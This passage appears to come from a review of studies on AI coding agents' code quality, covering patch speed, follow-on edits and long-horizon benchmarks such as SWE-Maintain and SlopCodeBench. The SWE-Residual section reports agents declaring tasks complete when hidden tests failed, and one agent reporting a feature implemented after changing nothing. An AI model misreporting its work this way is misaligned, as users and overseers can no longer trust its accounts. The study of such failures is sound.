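Peng and colleagues measured the speed of patches that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max wrote for SWE-bench Verified and a newer benchmark, SWE-bench-Live. They used each task's fail-to-pass test as the workload. Because one run was too short to time, they repeated the test until the total took several seconds, which required a median of 16,000 repetitions. If a test uses ten rows, repeating it makes the timing more precise but doesn't show how the patch handles larger inputs.

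At that size, agents' patches were about as fast as the developers'. On the 211 tasks that all four models solved, each model's patches executed, on average, between 98.9 and 100.7 percent as many instructions as the developers' patches. Most of the differences that Peng and colleagues detected were tiny. However, they had to exclude tests that read files or used a network, which would have revealed repeated file reads or database queries.

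One of the larger differences came from the astronomy library Astropy. Its developers had stopped using a package for comparing version numbers, which cut the library's loading time from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds but introduced a bug. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen fixed the bug by bringing the package back. Their patches passed the test but executed 2.1 times as many instructions as the developers' fix.

Qi and colleagues come closer to measuring growth, because they ran the 30 merged performance fixes at three input sizes. At the largest, 18 achieved the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine had no significant gain or made the program slower. Eight of the 30 were slower than the old code at one or more sizes. In the Java library java-util, an agent replaced a simple scan with a binary search. The new code was 9 percent slower with the four keys in the pull request's test and 4.8 times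 faster with 600. It also failed to find a key when the keys had been inserted in descending order.

The tests in these pull requests would rarely have shown that a fix brought no improvement. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed there too. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that were easy to run in isolation, and the pull requests date from October 2025 or earlier, so the proportions may well differ for current agents working on larger systems.

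There is little evidence on how well agents' ordinary repository changes handle larger inputs. Gong and colleagues and Le and colleagues tested standalone functions, Peng and colleagues used one input size, and Qi and colleagues studied only changes meant to improve performance. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025), which sorted agents' performance pull requests by topic, describes the evidence of measurable improvement as limited. None of these studies fits growth rates to agents' bug fixes and compares them with those of the developers' fixes. SWE-bench supplies the reference patches for such an experiment, so the main work would be writing code to generate larger inputs.

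### Choosing a plausible size

TRACE selects the most demanding inputs it can find, whether or not anyone would use them. One of the two numbers in its greatest-common-divisor example is 2,147,483,647, the largest value a Java `int` can hold. That value is a fair test for a mathematical function meant to work for any `int`, but it is an unrealistic number of products for one page of the web shop.

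For running time, an evaluator can start with the largest input in use today and estimate its growth over the period the code has to last. A shop with 1,000 products that grows by half each year will have 10,000 in about six years and a million in about 17. A test with 10,000 products is therefore easy to justify, but one with a million needs a specific reason, such as a plan to import another retailer's catalogue. The evaluator also has to set a time limit in advance. The quadratic function takes one second on 10,000 rows, which may be acceptable for a job that runs overnight.

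Public libraries need to handle a wider range of input sizes, because their authors don't know who will use them or for how long. Bloch's binary search had to work for any array that Java allowed, even one larger than anyone had yet created.

Forecasts are less useful for hard limits, because an input can exceed one suddenly. A mistake elsewhere pushed Cloudflare's list of features from 60 to above its limit of 200 within minutes. A tester should therefore try an input exactly at the limit and another just above it, however unlikely they seem. This usually takes little work when the limit is low, as with a file of 201 features. The program should reject a file above the limit and continue with the last valid one. After the outage, Cloudflare said it would check the configuration files it generates as strictly as files from its users.

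## Whether agent-written code makes the next edit harder

Some change-dependent faults appear only when someone edits the code again, as the missing `xrange` in parse_crontab did. To measure how often agents leave such faults, researchers give an agent a second task that builds on code an agent wrote earlier. The experiment needs a comparison, because a failure on the second task can be attributed to the earlier code only if the same task succeeds when started from different code.

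### One later task, two starting points

In a paired design, an agent attempts the same later task twice, with the same instructions and tests, starting once from the developers' code and once from agent-written code.

In the web shop, the later task might be to let the owner choose the page size. If the agent succeeds when it starts from the developer's general formula but fails when it starts from its own hard-coded `(items + 9) // 10`, the difference counts against its earlier code.

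Pairs in which both attempts succeed or both fail don't affect the difference in success rate. If *D* pairs succeed only from the developers' code and *A* pairs only from the agent's, the difference over *n* pairs (agent's minus developers') is (*A* − *D*)/*n*. A single pair with different outcomes is very weak evidence, since an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on an identical one. A *D* larger than *A* over many pairs would be evidence that the agent's code makes the next edit harder.

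Two studies from 2026 use this design, and their conclusions appear to conflict.

### CodeThread: rewrite a function, then change it

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, introduce CodeThread, a method that turns one benchmark task into two:

1. Take a task from SWE-bench or a similar benchmark. Delete the bodies of the target functions, but keep their names and parameters.
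2. Have a language model describe what the missing code should do, and have an agent write it again.
3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes all the pass-to-pass tests and still fails all the fail-to-pass tests.
4. Give the agent the benchmark's original issue twice, once on the developers' code and once on its own version.

Step 3 is meant to ensure that the two versions do the same thing and that the later task remains unsolved in both. The starting pool had 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. About half reached step 4 (704 for the model GLM 4.7 and 754 for MiniMax M2.5), although Patel and colleagues write that the filter kept a large majority.

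For 406 tasks, all four models have results. The table adds up the published figures for those tasks.

| Model | Solved from developers' code | Solved from agent's code | Difference in points | Range across benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.2% | 47.0% | −6.2 | −7.7 to +6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 46.1% | 0.0 | −12.5 to +3.1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 52.2% | 42.6% | −9.6 | −13.1 to −3.0 |
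| MiniMax M2.5 | 53.4% | 47.3% | −6.2 | −6.9 to 0.0 |

The drop of "up to 13.1%" in the abstract is the largest among 16 results, one for each model on each benchmark. Twelve of the 16 are losses, three are gains and one is zero. The average loss over all four models is about 5.5 points. Some of the extreme values come from FeatBench, which contributed only 16 shared tasks. GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points there is a difference of two tasks, and Claude's gain of 6.2 points is a difference of one.

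Across all the tasks each model attempted, the two versions had different results in 454 pairs. The developers' code did better in 292 of those (64.3 percent), and the agents' code did better in 162. Refactoring tasks, which reorganize code without changing what it does, had the largest average loss (8.2 points), and bug fixes had the smallest (4.1 points).

### Changed error handling predicts failure better than complexity

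Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predict which starting point succeeds when only one does. A language model labelled how each agent-written version differed from the original. When the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors, the odds that only the developers' version would succeed were 1.83 times as high (95 percent interval 1.15 to 2.92).

None of the four measures of the rewritten code's size and complexity had a detectable effect. For cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function, the odds ratio was 0.92, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.61, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

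In a C program that manages a cluster of servers, for example, the developers' function returns zero when a call fails, to signal the failure to the rest of the program. The agent's version searches the error message for certain words and, if it finds them, prints the error and continues. In a Python project, the developers' function rejects a call with two lists as arguments, but the agent's version accepts it. The later patch edited a different function, and a test that expected the rejection failed.

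In the Python case, the agent's code did not make the next edit harder. The function already accepted a call that it should have refused, and the old tests did not include such a call. If refusing it was a requirement, the code was already faulty, and the new tests for the later task exposed the fault. In CodeThread, "functionally equivalent" means only that both versions pass the existing tests.

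Differences like these explain only part of the gap. A language model examined 262 of the 292 cases that the developers' code won, and in 54 of them it traced the failing test to a specific earlier difference. Even if all 54 would have succeeded without that difference, the developers' code would still have won 238 to 162.

The instructions may also have caused some of the differences. The sample description that Patel and colleagues publish requires the agent to raise an error if two inputs have incompatible dimensions, but none of the steps it lists for the function includes such a check. An agent that follows the description will add a check that the developers' code may never have had.

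Other evidence also suggests that tidiness has little effect on whether an agent succeeds. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compares pairs of repositories with the same behaviour, one cleaner than the other. In 660 trials, Claude Code solved tasks equally often in both, though it used 7 to 8 percent fewer tokens on the cleaner code. However, *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models were more likely to break a program when working on code with a low CodeHealth score. Structural problems, such as overly complex functions, lower the score.

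### SWE-Maintain: working on top of one's own mistakes

Pan and colleagues took the parse_crontab case from SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three tasks each. When the researchers replayed the developers' patches in order, the tests for earlier tasks kept passing, except where the developers had deliberately changed the behaviour. If a test that passed in that replay fails during the evaluation, the agent's work is responsible.

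Five coding systems, each run with GPT-5.6 Luna and with DeepSeek V4 Flash, attempted the second and third tasks from both starting points, producing 1,996 pairs. CodeThread discards agent-written code that fails the old tests, but SWE-Maintain carries it forward whether or not it works. A test failure is inherited if a test of earlier work already fails in the next task's starting code.

The table shows the agent's success rate when starting from its own earlier code minus its success rate when starting from the developers' code, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

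| Later tasks | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Inherited code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Inherited code passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Same, and next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

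Agents did worse on their own code in all ten combinations of system and model. The loss on the new task grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third. About 92 percent of the total loss on new tasks came from the pairs with inherited test failures.

Pan and colleagues found that inherited code did not make the next edit measurably harder when it had passed the earlier tests. The last row of their results excludes 10 tasks that the agent's earlier work had already solved and 18 that they could not check.

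The 14.0-point figure needs some care because it counts an agent as failing if it starts with a failing test and does only what the new task requires. The 7.6-point loss on the new task avoids this problem. Differences between the names chosen by the agent and the developers do not fully explain that loss, which was still 4.4 points when the inherited failures consisted only of wrong results.

In 28 percent of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. The next attempt then started without a feature it may have needed, so the problem was missing code rather than badly written code.

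These conditions are harsher than those in most real projects. The agents never saw the tests from earlier tasks, and nobody rejected a failed patch before the next task began. A team that adds tests with each change and refuses to merge failing code would probably start its changes from the situation in the last two rows more often.

### Why agents leave inherited faults in place

Only 1.9 percent of the tasks that began with an inherited failure ended with all the tests passing. One sequence comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads patches. The first task was to add a helper that accepts a patch as a piece of text:

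```python
return cls(StringIO(data))       # developers
return cls(diff.splitlines())    # agent
```

`StringIO` makes text behave like an open file and keeps the character that ends each line. The agent's first solution used `splitlines()`, which removes that character, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make the library's main class accept text directly. The agent used `StringIO` and succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the line-splitting code and failed again for the same reason.

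In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency under more extreme conditions. They collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete although its work failed the hidden tests. They then gave another agent the same request and the unfinished work, without mentioning that anything was wrong. In the 165 cases involving code repositories, the unfinished work already passed a median of 98.4 percent of the tests.

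All five models did worse when they started from the nearly finished work than when they started from the original code. On the repository tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 72.2 to 20.0 percent and GPT-6 Sol from 65.6 to 33.5 percent. In most failed attempts (59 to 88 percent, depending on the model), exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The models could pass most of these tests when they started from the original code.

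The agents looked at the earlier work, but they often opened files that the previous agent should have changed and left them unchanged too. None discarded the earlier work and started again. In one case, Gemini ran the project's tests, which passed, and reported that it had implemented the feature, although it had changed nothing.

Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. A human programmer who found a feature that looked finished and a passing test suite might also conclude that little was left to do. In practice, the person making the request would often explain what was still wrong. The drops of 20 to 50 points therefore do not apply to ordinary follow-on tasks, but they help explain why an agent would build on a fault rather than repair it.

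### Are passing changes a worse foundation?

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain disagree less than their main results suggest. CodeThread finds a loss of about 5 points on code that passes the old tests, while SWE-Maintain finds no measurable loss. SWE-Maintain's estimate of +2.7 also requires earlier tests to pass, and its interval allows a loss of at most half a point. For the new task alone, the estimate is −1.1 and the interval allows a loss of up to 3.8 points. CodeThread's average loss on SWE-bench Verified, over all attempted tasks, is 3.1 points, which falls inside that interval. Most of CodeThread's overall gap comes from SWE-Bench Pro, where the loss is 6.4 points.

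The size of the changes may be part of the reason, since a larger change has more places where it can depend on an earlier decision. The developers' patches in SWE-Maintain change a median of 17 lines, in projects with a median of 1,744 lines. SWE-Bench Pro's later tasks change almost 11 functions on average.

Chance is a serious problem for the individual results, because both studies ran each attempt once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the same agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times and found that scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One of their agents solved 76.2 percent of tasks at least once in five runs and 49.1 percent all five times, so 27.1 percent of tasks had mixed results. On a task with mixed results, two runs picked at random from the five disagree 40 to 60 percent of the time, so two runs of this agent disagreed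 on about 11 to 16 percent of all tasks. The same calculation for a weaker agent gives 15 to 22 percent.

In about 18 percent of CodeThread's pairs, one attempt succeeded and the other failed. Most of these 454 splits could have happened even if both attempts had started from the same code, which may be why the features that Patel and colleagues measured predict the winner so poorly. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why the developers' code won 292 of them, since coin tosses would give it about 227, with a standard deviation of about 11. In SWE-Maintain, both attempts at the first task start from identical code, so that task serves as a check. The difference there was 1.8 points in the other direction.

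Each study also selects its cases. SWE-Maintain's 619 pairs come from sequences in which the agent had done well so far, and these were easier. Starting from the developers' code, agents solved the new task and kept earlier tests passing in 54.3 percent of these pairs, compared with 23.7 percent of cases where the agent's own history contained failures. Easier tasks limit the conclusion because a simple earlier change gives an agent few opportunities to write code that is hard to extend, though they do not bias a paired comparison toward either side.

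CodeThread's selection is more troubling because it works against the agents. For a bug fix, the later task is to repair a bug in the developers' code. If an agent rewrites the function without that bug, its version passes the fail-to-pass tests, so step 3 discards it while keeping versions that reproduce the bug. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may cause selection bias but do not estimate how much.

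Models may also have seen the developers' code in training. A model that has memorized a project's fix can apply it more easily to the original function than to a rewritten one. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* found a similar effect from harmless rewrites on SWE-bench Verified, although its rewrites altered much more of each project than CodeThread's do. Even so, memorization alone could produce a loss as large as CodeThread's.

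Pan and colleagues reply that an advantage from memory should also appear when the agent's earlier code passes its tests, and they find no disadvantage there. The argument is reasonable for SWE-Maintain, whose projects are mostly small, but it barely applies to the famous repositories in SWE-bench.

Differences between models are harder to interpret. In CodeThread, GPT-5 lost nothing overall and GLM lost almost 10 points. Each model continued from its own code, so GPT-5 may write code that is easier to extend or may be better at working with awkward code. The two models in SWE-Maintain were the weakest at writing tests of the six in TestSuiteBench. Stronger models would probably leave fewer inherited failures, which should reduce the overall loss.

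The two studies also apply different standards for passing. The inherited code in SWE-Maintain has passed tests aimed at the tasks the agent had just done, while the code in CodeThread has passed only the project's existing tests, which may barely exercise the rewritten function. CodeThread's "passing" code therefore probably contains more undetected faults.

The two studies suggest that agent-written code is worse to build on mainly when it is already wrong. Neither shows that correct agent-written code is harder to extend, though a loss of two or three points is still possible, particularly on large tasks.

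### An experiment that would decide it

A better experiment would separate code that is already wrong from code that is correct but hard to change:

1. Choose tasks from private projects, or from commits newer than the models. Write the later task and its tests before anyone sees the earlier patches.
2. For each earlier task, collect the reference patch, a patch by a second programmer, patches by several agents, and a copy of the reference patch with its code rewritten but its behaviour unchanged.
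3. Test all the versions against each other on many inputs, including invalid ones. Record which versions pass the project's own tests and which also pass this stricter comparison.
4. Have several agents attempt the later task from every version, including versions that other agents wrote.
5. Repeat each attempt several times.

If the gap disappears among versions that pass the stricter comparison, it came from undetected faults already in the code. If agents' patches still do worse than the second programmer's, the agents' code is harder to change. Lower scores on the rewritten reference patch would show how much the models depend on familiar code. Step 4 would show whether GPT-5 is better at writing the initial patch or at making the next edit.

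The number of repetitions matters because the remaining effect is small. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36.

### When a person makes the next edit

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain measure only how well agents build on existing code. People may have different difficulties, for example with code that is correct but long or unusual. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested people instead, in a controlled trial with 151 participants, 95 percent of whom were professional developers.

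In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. Some used an AI assistant and some did not, mostly depending on whether they usually worked with one. In the second phase, the researchers gave each new developer one of these solutions at random to extend without AI. Among those who finished, 40 had received code written with an assistant and 35 code written without one.

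| Result of the second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Mean CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For completion time, the 95 percent interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the trial is compatible with both a large benefit and a slowdown of about a fifth. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase but got 75, which gave them a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17 percent chance of detecting a small one.

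The measurements were also rough, because about half of the participants did not finish in one sitting and many of the recorded times are participants' own estimates. Only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, so the completion times exclude anyone who gave up because the inherited code was too confusing.

All the inherited solutions had passed acceptance tests, so the trial resembles the part of SWE-Maintain in which earlier tests pass, and it too did not find later edits measurably harder. But it took place in late 2024, mostly with tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. A developer steered the work and could correct it before anyone else saw it. Borg and colleagues did not observe any autonomous agent doing the whole task, so the result may not hold for patches that nobody has read closely.

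For newer agents, the evidence on people who later edit the code is observational. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed more than 1,000 files in 100 popular repositories. Agent-written files changed less often than human-written files, and people made most of the changes. The most common reason for changing an agent-written file was to extend a feature, while changes to human-written files were mostly bug fixes.

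This could mean that the agents' files had fewer bugs, or that agents tend to work on less important parts of a project, where few users would run into a bug. The number of changes does not show how long each one took, or how often somebody left a file alone because it was too hard to follow.

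## What happens when an agent keeps extending its own code

The follow-on-edit experiments stop after two or three tasks. If each change makes the next one slightly harder, the effect might become obvious only over a longer series. Three benchmarks from 2026 test agents on longer series.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight successive specifications called checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent writes the first version from scratch and then extends its own code at each later checkpoint. Its files carry over from one checkpoint to the next but the conversation does not, so it has to work out its earlier decisions from the code.

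Each specification describes only behaviour a user can observe, such as the commands a program accepts and the output it prints. It names no internal functions or classes, which leaves the design to the agent. The agent sees a few examples but never the tests or their results, so it may carry an early mistake through the rest of the problem.

### A search tool that gains new languages

One of the problems is a command-line tool for searching source code. Its five checkpoints are:

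1. Find exact text and text patterns in Python files.
2. Support JavaScript and C++.
3. Match code by its structure, for example any call to `print` whatever its argument.
4. Search for particular kinds of code element, and rewrite matches automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

Either of these fragments would do for the first checkpoint:

```python
# Language written into the logic
if path.suffix == ".py":
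    search(path, "python")

# Language looked up in a table
LANGUAGES = {".py": "python"}
if path.suffix in LANGUAGES:
    search(path, LANGUAGES[path.suffix])
```

At the second checkpoint, the table needs nine more file extensions, while the other version needs new branches in every place that assumes Python. This is still a small job, because searching for text works the same way in any language. But from the third checkpoint on, the tool must parse each language, and by the fifth it handles six languages and four types of rule. Adding the last three languages takes 12 new pieces of code in the worst case, where the program has separate code for every combination of language and rule type, but only three if all its parsers share a common interface.

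The new languages were foreseeable. The first specification already lets each rule list the languages it applies to, and requires every result to name its language, although Python is the only permitted value. But nothing in it suggests that the tool will later have to parse code, so it would be harsh to blame an agent for not preparing for that.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline in the code itself. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They combine a function's cyclomatic complexity (CC), its number of independent paths, with its length in source lines (SLOC):

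mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

Erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

Here is the calculation for an invented program with three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_rules` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `find_matches` | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| `print_results` | 2 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

Only `find_matches` is above the threshold, so erosion is 96/118, or 0.81. With two fewer branches in that function, erosion would be zero. It would also be zero if a programmer split the function in half, even though the program would still have the same branches. A minor edit can therefore change a small program's score sharply, so averages over many programs are more informative.

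Verbosity is the share of lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code:

Verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both / all lines

Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are duplicated or flagged as wasteful. A 200-line program with 30 flagged lines and 20 duplicated ones, 10 of which are both, has a verbosity of 40/200, or 0.20. The researchers wrote 137 rules to flag wasteful patterns, basing some of them on complaints that programmers post on social media.

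### Few checkpoints pass every test

The benchmark has three solve rates. The core rate counts checkpoints that pass the tests for behaviour the specification explicitly describes. The isolated rate requires all new tests to pass, including those for errors and unusual cases. The strict rate also requires all tests from earlier checkpoints to pass.

GPT-5.5 had the best strict rate of the 15 models in the original study, at 14.8 percent (29 of 196 checkpoints). No model completed a whole problem. More recent results come from *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, one of the project's funders. The table combines both sets of results, using the highest-effort run listed for each of the four newest models.

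| Model | Core | Isolated | Strict | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 20.9% | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.4% | 27.6% | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.9% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

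GPT-6 Astra has the best strict rate on the leaderboard, but it solved only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. The leaderboard had no results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

Part of the difficulty comes from the scoring, because one failed test fails a checkpoint and agents have to infer some edge cases that the specification leaves out. Orlanski and colleagues checked that every problem was solvable in principle, but they give no human score, so it is hard to know how well a good programmer would do.

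Code structure usually got worse as agents extended their code. Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent, where a run is one agent working through one problem. In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line `main()` function that used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library call with a loop that handles seven options, each in two nearly identical branches.

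In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski attributes such functions to agents' habit of copying and pasting code instead of reorganizing it when the specification changes. The measurements fit this description. Over the course of a problem, duplication grew by 96 percent, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by 0.3 percent.

### Agents' programs and 473 human repositories

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each one's history.

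| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Agents' code is about twice as eroded as human code and 2.3 times as verbose. Verbosity also rises over time in most human projects, so the increase is not unique to agents. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity of 0.16 is below the human average. The leaderboard's site describes more rules for wasteful patterns than the original study used, but extra rules would raise a score, so they would not explain Astra's low one.

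Orlanski and colleagues also report that, per step, erosion grows five times as fast in agents' code as in human code, and verbosity 6.6 times as fast. I would not put much weight on these ratios, because the steps are so different. For agents, a step is a checkpoint that adds a major feature to a program that may be a few hours old, while in the human data it is the interval between two sampled commits, sometimes in a project with two million lines. A fairer test would have people work through the same 36 problems.

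A deliberate design choice can also produce a high score. The machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

### Asking the agent for cleaner code

Two alternative prompts were used to test whether agents write better-structured code when asked to. The first was a list of habits to avoid, such as very large functions, deep nesting and unusual defensive checks. The second was an instruction to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards. The table shows the effect of the first alternative, with the ordinary prompt's result on the left of each arrow.

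| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The abstract's figure of "up to a third" understates the reduction in erosion. The code still generally got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Only GPT-5.4 with the first prompt ended with better-structured code than it started with. The prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12 percent.

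Cleaner code did not help the agents pass more checkpoints. GPT-5.5's strict total fell from 29 to 18, although each combination had only one run, so chance may account for some of the drop. The prompt may also have done harm, since an agent that avoids defensive checks may leave out error handling that the hidden tests require.

### SWE-Milestone: months of development in real projects

Agents in SlopCodeBench write programs from scratch, whereas most programmers work on existing projects. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore built *SWE-Milestone* from parts of the commit histories of seven open-source projects in five languages. They used AI agents to group related commits into 98 milestones, each with a written specification. The original developers changed an average of 570 lines across 27 files per milestone.

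A milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the ones it depends on. The agent works in the same repository throughout and can run tests, but it cannot resubmit a milestone. In a separate condition, it starts each milestone from the developers' code instead of its own.

The score combines progress on the new task with damage to existing behaviour:

Recall = new tests fixed / new tests required

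Precision = (new tests fixed + 1) / (new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)

Score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Models scored above 80 percent on milestones attempted separately. But in continuous work, the best score was 38.0 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6, and no agent fully completed more than 13.4 percent of milestones. On the scikit-learn library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2 to 21.1 percent.

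Breaking even a small share of the old tests lowers the score sharply. An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. If an agent makes all 17 new tests pass but breaks 62 old ones (1 percent), precision is 18/80 and the score is 0.37. Tests that the agent broke earlier seem to count again at each later milestone, so one unrepaired mistake can lower many scores. The large drop therefore does not mean that agents lost most of their ability to write new features.

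The high scores on separate milestones partly reflect how the researchers prepared the specifications. Annotators had a strong agent attempt each milestone from the developers' code and added missing details when it failed. They also replayed the full sequences to look for gaps, so unclear specifications probably explain little of the drop.

### When the tests pass but an interface is gone

Deng and colleagues also describe patches that pass the tests but remove something later code might need. One comes from Nushell, a command shell written in Rust. The task was to report an error when `break` or `continue` appears outside a loop. The developers added a check that calls `is_in_loop()` and made an exception for one known false alarm.

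The agent deleted `is_in_loop()`, removed the checks that used it, and suppressed the error across all blocks of code. The tests still passed because another function happened to catch the misplaced statement. According to Deng and colleagues, the specification required the removed check. If so, the patch already had a fault that the tests missed. The missing function is a separate problem that would matter only if a later change required checking whether code is inside a loop.

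In a second Nushell task, the agent changed how an error message stores the type a command should have returned. The developers kept a structured `Type` value, while the agent stored text. Both versions passed the tests for the new feature. A later feature that offers to convert a value to the expected type could use the developers' `Type` value directly, but it would have to parse the agent's text and might break if someone changed the wording.

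These predictions are plausible, though a programmer could restore `is_in_loop()` from the project's history fairly easily. Deng and colleagues do not show either change causing a later milestone to fail. They chose the cases as illustrations, so we also don't know how common such patches are.

### SWE-CI: repeated rounds toward a known target

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a third design. Each of its 100 tasks starts with an old version of a Python project and the tests from a later version, which is an average of 233 days newer. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent edits the code. An external system then reruns the tests, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. Unlike in SlopCodeBench, the agents can see the tests.

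After round *i*, the normalized change *a*ᵢ is the share of the gap to the later version that the agents have closed. If fewer tests pass than at the start, *a*ᵢ is instead the loss as a negative share of the tests that originally passed. The overall result, EvoScore, is a weighted average:

EvoScore = Σ γ^*i* *a*ᵢ / Σ γ^*i*

Setting γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose 80 of 100 tests pass at the start, then 90, 95 and 76 pass after the first, second and third rounds. The values of *a* are 0.5, 0.75 and −0.05. EvoScore is 0.40 with γ = 1 but 0.26 with γ = 2, because the drop came in the last round.

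Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. This is good evidence that agents often cause regressions, but weaker evidence that their code becomes harder to maintain. The agents tend to fix the easy tests first, so progress would slow even if the code stayed easy to maintain. Chen and colleagues also report that regressions became more frequent in later rounds for most models, but this was only 12 of the 20, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely.

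### Failing tests or decaying structure?

An agent's results can get worse over a series of changes because its code becomes harder to modify, or because it never repairs what it has already broken. A strict score does not distinguish between these two causes.

SlopCodeBench's rates partly separate failures on earlier tests from failures on new ones. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 55 checkpoints but met the strict standard at only 29 of them. At the other 26, about 16 percent of its 167 strict failures, it failed only tests from earlier checkpoints. At the remaining 141, it failed at least one new test, in some cases perhaps because an earlier feature was missing or wrong.

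The average core rate also fell, from 64.6 percent at the first checkpoint of a problem to 35.5 percent at the last. Tangled code could explain the drop, but so could harder specifications or unrepaired faults. There was no comparison in which agents received a clean, correct program at the later checkpoints.

The results of SWE-Milestone point mainly to accumulated failures as the cause of the decline. Over a series of tasks, agents kept fixing new tests at a nearly steady rate, but precision stopped improving. Sometimes a faulty change prevented later tests from running at all. In SWE-Maintain, too, almost all of the loss on new tasks came from code that already failed earlier tests. An agent that repaired its regressions promptly might avoid much of the decline, even if its code were no more elegant.

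### Do the structural measures predict trouble?

Orlanski and colleagues checked whether the state of the code at one checkpoint predicts the result at the next. The table shows some of the correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure of the current code | Pass rate at next checkpoint | Cost of next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
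| Share of duplicated code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of the worst function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next change will succeed, and halving it in the prompt experiment did not raise solve rates. The number of lines is a better predictor, but programs grow at each checkpoint and later specifications may be harder, so size may not be what causes the failures. In CodeThread, Patel and colleagues found that the size and complexity of the earlier code did not predict failure, but changed error handling did.

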